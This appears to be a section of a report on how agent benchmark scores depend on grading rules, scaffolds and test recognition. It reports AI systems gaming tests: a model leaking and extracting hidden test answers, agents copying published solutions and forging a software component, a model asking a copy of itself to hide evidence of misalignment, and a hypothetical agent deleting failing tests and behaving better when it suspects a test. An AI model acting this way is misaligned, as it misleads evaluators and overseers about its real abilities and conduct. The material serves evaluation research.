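The effect of a time limit on scores depends partly on how unfinished work is graded. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those passed anyway. Counting all 78 as failures would have lowered the model's score from 94.9% to about 85%.

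### What counts as a success

In the restaurant task from *ShellBench*, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. The request also asked them to name the files that settled the budget and the timing, and 331 attempts failed only on that requirement. Scoring only the choice of venue would have raised the pass rate from 29% to 98%.

The strict rule also affected some scaffolds more than others. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't name the sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without its criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place among the scaffolds to first.

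Results also depend on how many attempts count. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time. The 75.1% figure is the right one for someone who can check three answers and keep the best, while the 48.8% figure is more relevant to someone using an agent that works unattended.

When a program can't apply a scoring rule, a model usually does, and it makes mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of *ShellBench*, including its own attempts. It agreed with people on 89.9% of the individual criteria they checked (kappa 0.75). In a separate check, 40 unchanged submissions were graded repeatedly, and six of them received both a pass and a fail.

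### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The most extreme effect of a scoring rule comes from METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more than any other public model it had tested in ReAct. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

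METR then had to decide what those runs were worth.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To see why the gap is so wide, suppose the model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly once, cheats three times and fails twice. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating runs are excluded and 67% if cheating counts as success. In a suite with few long tasks, a few such changes can move the fitted curve a long way.

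Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most useful for estimating the model's upper limit. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success treats an exploit as evidence of the skill being tested. The figure of over 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its task suite. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

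Dan and colleagues' work suggests that rerunning tasks with shortcuts blocked can narrow the range. In their tests, a frontier model appeared to solve 351 tasks on which it had copied published solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts code. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The right number was therefore somewhere between none and all of the 351, and the tasks had to be rerun to find it. Some shortcuts are harder to block. When agents couldn't download a software component, a few forged one, and their work passed until the researchers graded it on a clean copy of the system.

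METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest horizons is partly due to the prompt.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring a system's propensities means assuming that it behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful for a model that can tell it is being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment".

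The evidence is uneven across models and scaffolds. In Codex, GPT-5 made offers to a user who wasn't there. It apparently didn't realise that it was in an automated test, and METR took this as a sign of poor situational awareness. The behaviour may be partly due to Codex, whose instructions assume a user is present.

Recognition can distort a measured tendency without changing the tendency. Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 20% of runs when it takes the work to be real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of an evaluator's runs, the measured rate will be

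$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\%$$

Its successor has the same behavioral tendencies but treats 95% of runs as likely tests, so its measured rate of bad behavior is 2.9%. The evaluator will report that the rate has halved, although users will see no change.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts capability tests less, as long as the model tries to do well. But a model that has worked out how a test is scored may aim for a high score instead of doing the task, so awareness could increase some kinds of bad behaviour while hiding others.

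METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR also mentions that OpenAI had reported attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

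Evaluators can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognises a test, and score those runs separately. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training against the reasoning would give the model a reason to hide its intentions, and OpenAI says it doesn't do this. A model may still recognise a test without writing that it has, so it is better to compare test results with real use, where OpenAI's monitoring of its internal systems found incidents. METR says it can't settle the question with tests before release, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

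### Testing several configurations

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated the reliability of agent leaderboards using 22 benchmarks. On the nine benchmarks they analysed separately, rankings of complete agents, each a model in a fixed scaffold, were more reliable (0.935 to 0.994 on a scale from 0 to 1) than rankings of the models alone (0.148 to 0.841).

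Adding tasks does little to help with models. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, two give 0.67 and five give 0.83. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Most of these benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of the interaction are rough.

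An evaluator first has to decide whether the question is about a model or an agent. A developer choosing a product only needs to test it in its usual settings. A claim about a model requires tests with several scaffolds, and preferably several prompt wordings and more than one effort setting. Evaluators could run fewer tasks from each benchmark and use some of the savings to test more scaffolds. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost over $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each would give a pooled reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

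The report should then give the range as well as the average, as METR did with its three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. It should also describe the configuration exactly enough for someone else to repeat the test:

- the model's version, its effort setting and the company that served it
- the scaffold's version, its tools and whether it had internet access
- the full prompt, the limits on tokens and time, and the number of attempts
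- the rule for success, including who or what judged it and how cheating counted

The company serving the model belongs on the list because providers sometimes replace a model under the same name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found, and some services run compressed versions by default. Koc and colleagues left one model out of one scaffold because they couldn't control which provider would serve it. Small software details matter too. In tests by Dan and colleagues, 13 runs failed because two scaffolds supplied a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader used.

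For the invented models, the report would include both results for each model. Model A fixed 72% of the bugs with full error messages and fifty attempts, and 48% with neither. Model B fixed 60% and 56% under the same two conditions. A developer whose scaffold returns full messages would choose A, and one who doesn't know which scaffold the agent will run in might prefer B.
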